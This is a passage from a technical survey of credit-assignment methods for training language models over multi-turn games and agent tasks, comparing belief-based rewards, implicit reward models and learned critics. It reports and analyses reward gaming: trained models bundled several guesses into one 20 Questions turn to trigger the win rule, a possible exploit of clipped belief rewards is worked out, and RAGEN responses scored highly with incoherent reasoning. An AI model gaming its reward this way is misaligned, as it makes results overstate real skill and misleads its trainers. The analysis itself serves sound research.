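A program could instead match conversations on facts that code can read, such as which fields of a booking are complete or who is still alive in a game of Werewolves. Such matches can improve a baseline without biasing the average update, but they are less suitable for estimating a bootstrapped value. A speech that persuades the village to vote out a werewolf changes none of those facts until the vote, so all the credit would go to the vote.

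## Can the model's own probabilities show which turns helped?

If the correct answer to a task is available during training, the training program can measure the probability the model assigns to that answer after every turn. A turn that raises the probability gets credit, even if the model fails in the end. This method needs no extra games and works even when positions never recur.

### Twenty questions about a hidden word

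*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method based on this idea, called ΔBelief-RL, and uses it to train language models to play 20 Questions. The model being trained has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret noun. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, is given the noun, answers the questions and ends the game when a question mentions it. The trained models had 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They were first trained to imitate another model's successful games, then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 secret words.

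After each answer, the program adds the phrase "Is the secret" to the record and reads off the probability that the model would continue with the true word. This probability is the belief $b_t$. The reward for a turn depends on how much the logarithm of the belief changed:

$$\Delta_t=\log(b_t/b_{t-1})$$

A question that raises the belief from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore scores log 2, or 0.69.

For an ideal reasoner, this would be an excellent measure of how useful a question is. A truthful answer can rule out other words but never the secret, so the secret's log-probability never falls. It rises by $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the reasoner had given to that answer. Averaged over the possible secrets, the gain is largest for questions that split the probability evenly, which are the questions a good player asks.

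Language models are far from this ideal. The raw changes ranged from about −22 to +24. An ideal reasoner would gain 24 only from an answer it had given a one-in-26-billion chance, so changes this large probably reflect wording more than information. The large falls must come from the model misreading an answer or from the answer being wrong. In two published games with the secret "honeycrisp", the answering model said yes in one game when asked if the secret was a red apple like a Granny Smith or a Fuji, and no to nearly the same question in the other.

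### What clipping does to the sum

The reward for turn $t$ has three parts:

$$r_t=r_{\text{end}}+\lambda\max(\Delta_t,0)+r_{\text{pen}},\qquad\lambda=0.1$$

Every turn receives the final result, $r_{\text{end}}$, which is 2 for a win and 0 otherwise. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The program then compares $r_t$ with the rewards at the same turn number in 16 games about the same word, and divides the difference by their standard deviation. Each turn gets credit only for its own belief gain and the final result, not for later belief gains.

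Clipping at zero means that a fall in belief costs nothing. Without it, the changes over a game telescope, meaning that the intermediate beliefs cancel as potentials do in shaping:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t=\log b_T-\log b_0$$

With clipping, they don't:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(\Delta_t,0)=\log b_T-\log b_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(-\Delta_t,0)$$

The last sum is the total of all the falls, so every fall that the model later recovers from adds to what it earns.

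| Change in belief | Unclipped | Clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total | 0.69 | 1.39 |

A model could exploit this by asking a confusing question that lowers its belief in the answer, then raising that belief again. The penalties prevent this only when the drop is small. One drop and recovery takes two extra turns, which reduce the reward by 0.10 in total, while recovering from a halved belief adds 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.07. The trick increases the total reward when the belief falls by more than a factor of 2.7, and much larger changes occur. The penalty for repetition would outweigh most recoveries, but only if the answering model identifies a reworded question as a repeat.

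It is also unclear how the 0.05 penalty works. If every game receives it at every turn, subtracting the average for that turn cancels it. It can matter only if it depends on the length of the whole game, or if finished games count as zeros in the average. Auzina and colleagues found that this penalty had the largest effect of their stabilizing terms, so their code presumably does something like this.

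Leaving later gains out of each question's reward is a better protection. A question that lowers the belief then earns nothing from the recovery two turns later, so training has no direct reason to make such questions more common. Summing the clipped gains would remove this protection. In the experiments, models trained with belief rewards asked fewer questions and repeated themselves less than models trained with GRPO, whereas the trick would have increased both.

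The shaping theorem doesn't cover this reward, because it applies to unclipped changes in a potential, summed to the end of the episode. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) stays closer to the theorem by using information about the answer as the potential. With a seven-billion-parameter model, its exact-match score was 11.8 percent higher than PPO's.

### How much did belief rewards help?

The table gives success rates in percent on words that the models had not seen in training.

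| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Trajectory-level GRPO | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| Belief rewards | 24.8 | 33.7 |

(Other tables in the same paper give 35.7 for the larger model with belief rewards.) DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model with about 670 billion parameters, found the word in 14.4 percent of games. When each model had eight attempts per word, the larger model's lead over GRPO shrank from 9.4 points to 4.9.

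Training was stable with the weight $\lambda$ at 0.05, worked best at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or more. At 0.5, a belief gain of 24 would add 12 to that turn's reward, six times as much as a win. Even at 0.1, it would add 2.4, slightly more than a win.

Clipping gave the most stable training of the five versions tried. Without it, large and often negative changes in probability outweighed the final result. The unclipped version has cleaner mathematics but trained worse, probably because most large falls were measurement errors rather than the result of bad questions. Using a smooth function to squeeze the changes into a fixed range removed too much of the variation between turns. Keeping only the gains and then rescaling them worked almost as well as plain clipping.

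The belief-trained model differs from the GRPO model in two ways: it has a new reward, and it gets turn-level credit, so a penalty for a repeated question applies to the turn that repeated it. Some of the gain over GRPO may come from the turn-level credit. Faster growth in belief also doesn't fully explain the differences in success. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, belief rose at about the same rate with all three kinds of training, but success rates differed by up to 15 points.

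The models also learned to exploit the rule that a game ended when they mentioned the secret. They listed several candidates in one question, and one game ended with a question that named three kinds of apple. The comparison with the GRPO models is still fair because they trained under the same rule, but the success rates overstate how well the models narrowed down the answer. A city-guessing game is a cleaner test because code checked that the model did not bundle several guesses into one turn. In that game, the larger belief-trained model beat the GRPO model by 12.6 points.

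Before training, Auzina and colleagues tested the signal by sampling eight questions at each turn and keeping the one that raised the belief most. Success rates rose for every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because using the secret to choose questions gives the player information about it. For example, a question that happened to name the secret word would probably score very well.

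### Information gain in search agents

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that answer factual questions by searching the web. After each search, the method, IGPO, writes the correct answer in the model's usual answer format and averages the model's log-probabilities for the answer's tokens. The change in this average is the turn's information gain, which IGPO does not clip. IGPO normalizes the gains and the final scores separately, then credits each turn with the sum of the normalized values from that turn onwards.

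That sum telescopes. Write $F$ for the final score and $p_t$ for the model's probability of the correct answer after turn $t$, with the answer itself given at turn $T$. Leaving out the normalization, the credit for a search at turn $t$ is

$$F+\log p_{T-1}-\log p_{t-1}$$

The last term depends only on what happened before the turn, so it works as a baseline. The middle term is the same for every turn and acts as a second outcome reward, measuring how probable the right answer was just before the model answered. IGPO's credit is therefore closer to trajectory-level credit with a good baseline than you would expect from its turn-by-turn rewards.

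In an example from the paper, the question asks for the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. The model looked up the noblewoman, then her parents, then her mother, and the three searches had gains of −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78. Wang, Dai and colleagues describe the first search as an error that IGPO penalizes. But its summed gain before normalization is +0.84, because the sum includes the gains from the two later searches. The first search was also a sensible way to start, so the negative gain was itself misleading.

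The second outcome reward helps when all 16 attempts at a question fail. GRPO alone provides no training signal in that case, but the attempts still differ in how close they brought the model to the answer. Weaker models fail more often and gained more, which is consistent with this explanation. Scores measure how many words the given answer shares with the correct one, averaged over seven sets of questions.

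| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The extra computation lengthened a training step by less than 0.02 percent.

The paper also lists IGPO as introducing no bias, which is too strong, because raising the probability of the right answer is not the same goal as raising the final score. In addition, IGPO normalizes before it sums, which penalizes long attempts if searches help on average. MARSHAL was designed to remove this flaw.

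*InfoPO* (2026) credits a turn by how much the reply to it changes the model's next action, so it doesn't require a known answer. To measure the change, the program compares the probabilities the model gives that action with the reply visible and with it hidden. A question to the user earns no credit if the answer changes nothing. But a misleading reply also changes the next action, so the method still relies on final results to tell useful information from distraction.

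### Ratios between two models

A further group of methods compares two models' probabilities for the response that the policy wrote. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, use this for conversations such as mathematics tutoring. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the policy and compares it with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of turn $k$ adds up the log-ratios of its tokens:

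$$S_k=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\phi(o_{k,t}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{k,t}\mid\cdot)}$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Nobody labels the turns. The program adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of the scores over a conversation, passed through the logistic function, predicts the conversation's final result. Tokens that are more common in successful conversations end up with positive scores.

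Adding up the token scores within a turn makes the signal steadier. In one tutoring conversation, ITPO ranked the first response highest from training step 20 onwards, while the scores of individual tokens kept fluctuating. In tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, ITPO also beat training on the final result alone.

A normalized version divides the final result $R$ among the turns in proportion to $\exp(S_k/\eta)$, where $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. This keeps the scale of the rewards fixed, but when the conversation succeeds, even a harmful turn gets a small positive reward. For example, if $R=1$, $\eta=1$ and three turns have scores of 2, 0 and −1, they get 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the conversation fails with $R=0$, every turn gets zero, so the method can't identify the turn that caused the failure.

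iStar, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, uses the policy's own previous version as the reference. It trains the second model on pairs of trajectories, one better and one worse, so that the better one gets the higher total score. Each step's score, normalized within the group, is then added to the trajectory-level advantage.

On WebShop, iStar succeeded on 86.5 percent of tasks, compared with 77.4 percent for RLOO and 84.1 percent for GiGPO. The lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Unlike GiGPO, iStar also works in open conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated social situations in which each speaker has a private goal. They report improvements of up to 14 and 48 percent, but on a ten-point scale the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points,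 or about 2 and 7 percent.

### Scoring a move in hindsight

Hindsight scoring, the idea behind a method called HCAPO, starts from the result and works back: given that the game was won, how likely was this move? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{win})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{win}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{win}\mid s)}$$

In the A/B game, the learner plays B half the time, but only a third of wins begin with B, so the ratio is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Multiplying the starting value of 0.45 by this ratio gives 0.30, the correct expected return after B. Subtracting 0.45 gives B's true advantage of −0.15, even when the learner plays B and happens to win.

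This works only if the hindsight probability is accurate. A program could estimate it by counting over many games, but in long tasks a language model would have to estimate it, and a model that has been told it won may simply assign higher probability to moves that look like winning ones.

On-policy self-distillation, which AgentOPSD applies to agents, uses a similar ratio. One copy of the model is given extra information, such as the answer or the result, and assigns probabilities to the tokens that the uninformed copy wrote. Tokens get positive credit if the informed copy gives them a higher probability than the uninformed copy did. In the A/B game, if a perfectly calibrated copy was told that the game was won, the log-ratio would be +0.29 for A and −0.41 for B. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) combines this general kind of distillation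 with information gain.

### Which of these contain a reward model?

Some of these methods do train a reward model, although the word "implicit" makes this less obvious. A reasonable criterion is that the method fits a set of weights to labels, results or preferences in order to score responses, then uses those scores as rewards in training.

| Method | Where the probabilities come from | Trained reward model? | Correct answer needed? |
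|---|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | The policy | No | Yes |
| IGPO | The policy | No | Yes |
| InfoPO | The policy, with and without the reply | No | No |
| ITPO | A second model fitted to final results | Yes | No |
| iStar | A second model fitted to pairs of trajectories | Yes | No |
| Hindsight scoring, self-distillation | The policy, with extra information in its prompt | No, unless the scorer has its own training | The answer or the result |

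Both ITPO and iStar fit the criterion, and their papers call the second model an implicit process reward model. ITPO is a borderline case because the sum of its scores through a given turn estimates how likely the conversation is to succeed, as a critic does. Unlike an ordinary critic's estimates, these scores are used to reward the policy, so errors in them can change what the policy learns to do.

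These two methods don't need step labels, but the policy can still exploit the scorer. Both retrain the scorer on fresh trajectories, which should reduce that risk. The methods without a reward model have a different weakness, since most of them require a known correct answer.

### When belief is a poor guide

Scoring turns against a known answer works only if no other answer is correct. One of IGPO's training questions asks who wrote *Childhood*, and the expected answer is Leo Tolstoy. The model found a book of that name by Nathalie Sarraute. Her name is also a correct answer, but the turn scored −0.81. Wang, Dai and colleagues often found this pattern in the training data and consider it the main reason that IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6 percent of test questions. GRPO also marks such answers wrong, but IGPO penalizes the searches that led to them as well.

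The model's belief in an answer can also rise without new evidence. If the model writes a lucky guess into its reasoning, that answer becomes more probable because it is in the text. To look for such problems, Wang, Dai and colleagues took questions that both IGPO and GRPO had answered correctly, removed the final answers and had another model infer them from the reasoning. It succeeded on 92.0 percent of IGPO's traces and 89.0 percent of GRPO's with the larger model. IGPO's reasoning was therefore at least as informative, but the test can't rule out lucky guesses, because a trace that states the answer without support would also pass.

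High gains may reflect how easy the question was more than how much the turns helped. *CIGPO* (2026) reports an average total gain of 4.06 in attempts that ended with a correct answer and 2.10 in those that ended with a wrong one, but warns that easier questions could account for the difference.

Training also changes the model that measures the gains, so the same question can earn a different reward a hundred training steps later, even though the question is no better or worse. IGPO treats the gains as fixed numbers during the update, so the update does not directly increase the probability of the answer, but the policy can still learn to write whatever increases it. Auzina and colleagues tried measuring belief with a lagged copy of the model, but that version also let large negative changes through, so its poor results are weak evidence about the effect of the lag.

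Zhang classifies ratios of this kind as model-dependent proxies unless someone calibrates them against continuations from the same position. 20 Questions would suit such a test well. A program could save a game partway through, play it out many times after each of two possible questions, and check whether the question with the larger belief gain leads to more wins. The published checks compare belief with the results of whole games, which is an easier test to pass.

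Many games have no single correct answer for the model to assign a probability to. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, and a negotiation can end well in several ways. In Kuhn poker, a program could measure the model's belief about the opponent's card, but that would reward learning the card instead of winning. A successful bluff wins chips by making the opponent fold without showing the card, so it may reveal very little.

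Werewolves is a better fit because the program stores each player's true role. Belief rewards could give a villager credit for working out who the werewolf is. But the villager must then persuade the others to vote out the werewolf, and a speech can persuade them without changing the speaker's own beliefs.

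## What does a learned critic add, and what bias does it bring?

A critic can learn from results alone, without the known answer that belief rewards require. It can also estimate the value of a position that occurs only once, which group comparisons can't do because they need the same position to occur more than once.

For language models, the critic is usually a second language model with an output layer that produces one number instead of token probabilities. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the simplest way to train one. The program records the return $Z_n$ that followed each position $s_n$ and adjusts the critic's weights $\phi$ to reduce the squared error:

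$$\min_\phi\sum_n\big(V_\phi(s_n)-Z_n\big)^2$$

The average return minimizes squared error, so the critic should learn to output 0.3 after B. Its only labels are the results the rules assign at the end of each game, so the method needs no reward model, and results from later games tend to correct its mistakes.

The program must compute credit before it fits the critic to the new games. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case of fitting the critic first, in which it has memorized the batch. Its predictions would leave no differences to learn from, so the update would be zero.

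With a critic, training needs only one game per task. In *Turn-PPO*'s experiments on WebShop, a batch of 256 games covered 256 tasks with PPO but only 16 with GRPO, which needs a group of games for each task. A critic also gives some credit when every attempt at a task fails, provided it predicted that some would succeed.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The basic quantity is the change in estimated value over one turn, plus any reward:

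$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$$

The value after the end of the game is zero. Adding up $n$ of these terms, each discounted by its distance from turn $k$, cancels the values in between and leaves an estimate that uses $n$ real rewards before relying on the critic:

$$\hat A_k^{(n)}=r_k+\gamma r_{k+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{k+n-1}+\gamma^nV(s_{k+n})-V(s_k)$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages these estimates over all $n$, with weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$ on the $n$-step one. The term $\delta_{k+l}$ appears in every estimate with $n>l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

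$$\hat A_k=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{k+l}$$

(GRAFT's Graph GAE adapts this formula to a graph of recorded positions.)

At $\lambda=1$, the sum is the full return minus $V(s_k)$. The critic is only a baseline, so it can't bias the gradient however wrong it is, but the credit includes all the luck in the rest of the game. At $\lambda=0$, only $\delta_k$ remains. The estimated value of the next position replaces the rest of the game, which is called bootstrapping. This removes the later luck, but errors in the estimate can bias the gradient.

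The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces variance. Schulman and colleagues explain that $\gamma<1$ biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, whereas $\lambda<1$ biases it only if the critic is wrong. In their experiments on simulated robots, $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and the bias at $\lambda=0$ was prohibitive.

### A critic that overrates B

With correct values and no discounting, the one-step credit for B is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 in every game, and the credit from the full return averages the same. If the critic overestimates the value of the position after B as 0.50, the one-step credit becomes 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05. The credit from the full return doesn't change, because the value after B cancels out of it.

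| $\lambda$ | Average credit for B, correct values | Average credit for B, value after B set to 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

Although B's credit has the wrong sign at $\lambda=0$, A gets +0.15, so the average update still favours A. The update has only a third of its proper strength, because the gap between the two credits has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10. The update would favour B only if the critic valued the position after B above 0.6. If the critic overrated the positions after A and B by the same amount, the gap would be correct and the error would do no harm. The bias therefore depends on whether the critic's errors differ between the positions a move can lead to.

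The same error does little harm at the second move, where 0.5 is only a baseline. It raises the average squared credit after B from 0.21 to 0.25.

In self-play, the critic's values also go out of date as the opponent changes. Once the opponent has learned the better reply to A–C, A's true advantage is only +0.05, but a critic with the old values keeps giving A a one-step credit of +0.15 until it has trained on enough new games.

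### Tokens or turns as the unit of time

PPO for language models usually treats each token as a step, which makes both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ hard to use over many turns. In a game of 20 turns with 500 tokens each, $\gamma=0.999$ per token multiplies the reward for a win by about 0.00005 at the first token, whereas $\gamma=0.99$ per turn multiplies it by 0.83 at the first turn.

A perfect critic can't repair this loss, because a win 10,000 tokens away is worth almost nothing under that discount. A low per-token $\lambda$ is less drastic because the critic's values can still pass information about the result back to earlier tokens. But at $\lambda=0.95$, a change in value 500 tokens later has practically no weight, so the training signal for early tokens depends entirely on the critic.

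*Turn-PPO* recommends setting both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for token-level PPO. Each token's credit is then the full return minus the critic's value estimate, which avoids critic bias but gives up the variance reduction from bootstrapping. Treating each turn as a single step makes it practical again to accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, and *Turn-PPO* found $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ to be a good choice in that setting.

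### From ArCHer to Turn-PPO

Turn-level critics for language models go back to *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024). One network estimates the expected return from a position, and another estimates the expected return after a complete response to it. The second estimate minus the first is the reward for training the response's tokens, replacing the reward model that single-response training would use. The result of the game affects this reward only through the two networks, so errors in their estimates bias it.

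When GPT-2, a small early language model, was trained to play Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 games to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. Much of this gain probably comes from reusing old games, which PPO discards. When ArCHer trained on only its latest 48 games in a similar guessing task, learning became unstable. Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case error bound for a token-level critic is larger than for ArCHer's critic by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the maximum response length. The factor is 7.6 for 64 tokens and $\gamma=0.95$, but it compares two upper bounds rather than actual errors.

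*Turn-PPO* trains on fresh games, as PPO usually does. Its critic takes the whole history up to the latest message from the environment as input and outputs one value for the turn. GAE runs over turns, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. The method takes no more compute than token-level PPO because the two networks process the same text. The reported scores are average rewards.

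| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop, Turn-PPO leads token-level PPO by only 0.01 to 0.03. Its larger gains on Sokoban may not come from credit assignment alone, because Turn-PPO also clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Response clipping blocks the update for a turn whose probability has changed too much, and it happened far more often than token clipping did.

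The paper also argues that token-level critics learn poorly because a step sometimes adds one token and sometimes a whole block of text from the environment, which pushes the critic towards an average value. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments compare rewards and don't test the critic's predictions.

### Combining turn and token values

Turn-level credit treats all the tokens in a response alike. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two output heads. One head predicts the return before each response, and the other predicts it before each token. The program runs GAE separately on both and combines the results:

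$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}\big)$$

Here $\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in response $k$. Subtracting it means that the turn advantage alone determines the response's average credit, and the token advantages only redistribute credit among the response's tokens.

VETTA sets $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for tokens and 0.95 for turns. With those token settings, every token advantage in a response contains the same return. Subtracting the response's mean advantage removes that return and leaves the critic's average value over the response minus its value just before the token. If those values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 for a three-token response, the adjustments are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2 before scaling by $\alpha$. The second token raised the estimate to 0.6 but gets the same adjustment as the first. The differences between tokens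 therefore depend entirely on the critic and identify the decisive token only roughly.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded on 91.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.1 and 67.4 percent for GiGPO. With seven billion parameters, it led the best alternatives by about one percentage point, scoring 95.5 percent against Turn-PPO's 94.3 on ALFWorld and 76.0 against GiGPO's 75.2 on WebShop. The reported spreads come from sampling answers repeatedly from the same trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

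An ablation on WebShop suggests that this difference could be large. Adding the two advantages without centering scored 55.0 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the full method. But turn-level credit alone scored 59.8 percent when the critic trained both heads and 68.0 percent when it trained only the turn head, so the critic's training affected the result about as much as the choice of credit did.

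*Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyGAE, which averages the token-level and turn-level advantages without centering. One critic with one output serves both levels if the discount for a turn equals the token discount compounded over the turn's length, $\gamma^I$ for $I$ tokens.

Their theorems give turn-level estimates a smaller bias and a larger variance than token-level ones. If $e$ is the critic's largest error, the bounds on bias are

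$$\Big(1+\frac{\gamma^I(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma^I\lambda}\Big)e\ \text{ per turn},\qquad \Big(1+\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}\Big)e\ \text{ per token}$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0.95$ and 100 tokens per turn, the two bias bounds are 1.03$e$ and 1.83$e$, while the variance bound is about 33 times larger per turn. The theorems compare upper bounds, so the actual bias and variance could rank differently.

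The bias result also depends on the discount, since both bounds equal $2e$ at $\gamma=1$. The turn-level bound is smaller at $\gamma=0.99$ because the discount multiplies the next turn's entire value, including the critic's error, by $0.99^{100}=0.37$. A win ten turns away is then weighted by about 0.00004, so the condition that allows one critic to be used at both levels removes the main benefit of discounting by turn.

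A three-billion-parameter model trained with HyGAE nevertheless averaged 91 percent success across five sets of visual tasks, compared with 81 percent for token-level PPO, 47 percent for turn-level PPO and 38 percent for GRPO. Turn-level PPO scored zero on three of four robot-arm tasks and 100 percent on the fourth, which looks more like failed training runs than slightly worse credit assignment.

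The two kinds of PPO ranked in the opposite order in VETTA's Sokoban experiments, although both papers trained versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Experiment | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETTA, sparse rewards | 28.7 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| VETTA, dense rewards | 60.9 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| HyGAE | 20 | 59 | 38 | 83 |

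The rewards and implementations differed, and in the HyGAE experiments token-level PPO varied by 21 points between runs. Combining both levels did best in each row, but each row comes from a paper that proposes such a combination. These results don't show whether turns or tokens are the better unit on their own.

### Are critics worth the extra network?

In VETTA's measurements, a full-sized critic took 152.0 seconds of each training step on ALFWorld and 92.2 on WebShop, about a quarter of the step. Keeping only the first two of the critic's 28 layers cut this to 19.7 and 7.9 seconds, or about 4 percent of a step. Critics also need careful tuning. *Turn-PPO* reports that the critic's learning rate had to be 5 to 10 times the policy's, and that small changes to either rate could make training fail.

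The main argument for using a critic despite this is that training is more stable. GRPO crashed in three of *Turn-PPO*'s five settings, and on WebShop neither removing the division by the standard deviation nor removing the penalty for drift prevented the crash. Using more tasks per batch only delayed it. On Sokoban, PPO didn't crash even though it used the same groups of 16 as GRPO, so greater task variety can't explain the difference there. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that HyGAE's training collapsed on Sokoban without a critic.

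The evidence from search agents is less clear. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, PPO with outcome rewards averaged 43.2 percent exact matches and GRPO averaged 35.1. But only 53 percent of GRPO's answers were in the correct format, against 90 percent of PPO's, which probably explains much of the gap. With merged rewards, PPO scored 42.9 and GRPO 41.4. The PPO baselines also collapsed often, and when they did, Wei and colleagues used the last stable version of the model.

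Direct tests of critics' predictions are less favorable. In the VinePPO experiments, the critic's estimates were much less accurate than those from nine continuations. In the C3 experiments, a critic's rankings of alternative messages agreed only weakly with those from replays. Both tests used mathematics problems, so they are indirect evidence about games. Zhang describes the quality of PPO's learned baselines as still debated.

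These findings can all be true. At $\lambda=1$, a poor critic adds some noise but no bias, and it may still be a better baseline than a group average that ignores the current position. At a low $\lambda$, the same critic could seriously misdirect training. Good results from token-level PPO with $\lambda=1$ are therefore no evidence that its critic is accurate enough for bootstrapping.

In VETTA, the two-layer critic gave a higher average success rate than the other two sizes tried, 8 and 28 layers. Perhaps two layers are enough to judge a position in these tasks, or perhaps PPO doesn't need very accurate values. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations, but continuation rollouts from saved positions could, and they would take little compute in a puzzle as small as Sokoban.

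## How does credit reach the reasoning inside a turn?

A critic or a set of replays can show that a turn was good, but the game program reads only the move. The credit goes to the whole response, including every sentence of reasoning. Write $c$ for the reasoning and $m$ for the move. The update for the turn is

$$A(s,m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid s,c)\big)$$

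The advantage depends only on the move, yet it also multiplies the term for the reasoning. (If the model can reread its earlier reasoning on later turns, the reasoning may affect those moves too.)

### A winning move for a false reason

Suppose the model plays crosses in tic-tac-toe and holds the top left and centre squares, while noughts hold the top middle and top right. The model writes that it must block at the bottom right because noughts have two squares in the right-hand column. Noughts have only one square there, but the bottom right square completes the crosses' diagonal, so the model wins.

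Suppose the model notices its diagonal and wins in 40 percent of attempts, miscounts the column but still makes the winning move in 20 percent, and plays elsewhere and loses in the other 40 percent. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average reward from this position is 0.6. Subtracting that average gives both the sound argument and the false one a credit of +0.4, while the losing attempts get −0.6. This credit is exactly right for the move and isn't affected by luck, so playing more games from this position won't produce different credit for the two arguments.

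The update still strengthens the sound argument more, but only because that argument was already more common. In a model with one adjustable weight per argument, the average change to each weight is the argument's probability times its credit, which is 0.16 for the sound argument and 0.08 for the false one. If the percentages were reversed, the false argument's weight would increase more.

Other positions can correct the habit. If the same miscount leads to a pointless block in one of them, that turn gets negative credit. But results can correct only errors that lead to worse moves.

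### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how rewarding whole trajectories during training affects reasoning. They used four tasks: Bandit, a single choice between two named options with random payoffs; Sokoban; Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a slippery grid; and WebShop. The models had half a billion parameters, or three billion for WebShop.

On Bandit and Sokoban, success rose and then collapsed, and the collapse came sooner with GRPO than with PPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was the more stable of the two, perhaps because random slips make positions hard for a critic to value. Both methods succeeded on WebShop. In Bandit, early responses contained varied reasoning about what the names suggested about the payoffs, while late ones repeated a fixed phrasing. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. It could arise as in the tic-tac-toe arithmetic,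 where the most common argument gains most from each good move.

They looked for warning signs in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task, the entropy of the output and the size of the gradient:

| Task | Spread of rewards drops | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Frozen Lake | Step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
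| Sokoban | Around step 10 | Falls at the same time | Step 110 |

The spread of rewards gave about 50 steps of warning on two tasks and none on Sokoban. A shrinking spread is also ambiguous, because rewards stop varying when every attempt succeeds. Entropy fell steadily in healthy runs and often moved erratically in failing ones. Runs rarely recovered after a gradient spike.

The remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the starting positions whose results vary most. It also uses a critic, removes the penalty for drifting from the original model, and lets probabilities rise further before clipping. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75 percent of the trajectories extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping half prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less, which makes sense because a group with identical results already gets zero credit under GRPO, whereas errors in PPO's critic can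 still produce an update.

Over 200 steps, the average length of the reasoning still fell from 66 to 18 tokens in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. In a version of Bandit with misleading names, where reasoning matters more, it fell only from 69 to 31. RAGEN's objective also divides by trajectory length, which favors short wins and may have contributed to the decline. SPIRAL's thinking collapse went further, to almost no reasoning.

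Whether the loss mattered depended on the task. After training on Bandit, a model that reasoned chose correctly 100 percent of the time with new names, compared with 81 percent for a model trained without reasoning. On Sokoban, the model that reasoned scored 21.5 percent and the other scored 20.7 percent. When the puzzle used unfamiliar symbols, the model without reasoning did better, scoring 26.2 percent compared with 18.8 percent. Wang, Wang and colleagues also found that some responses earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there. They conclude that training needs rewards that account for the reasoning.

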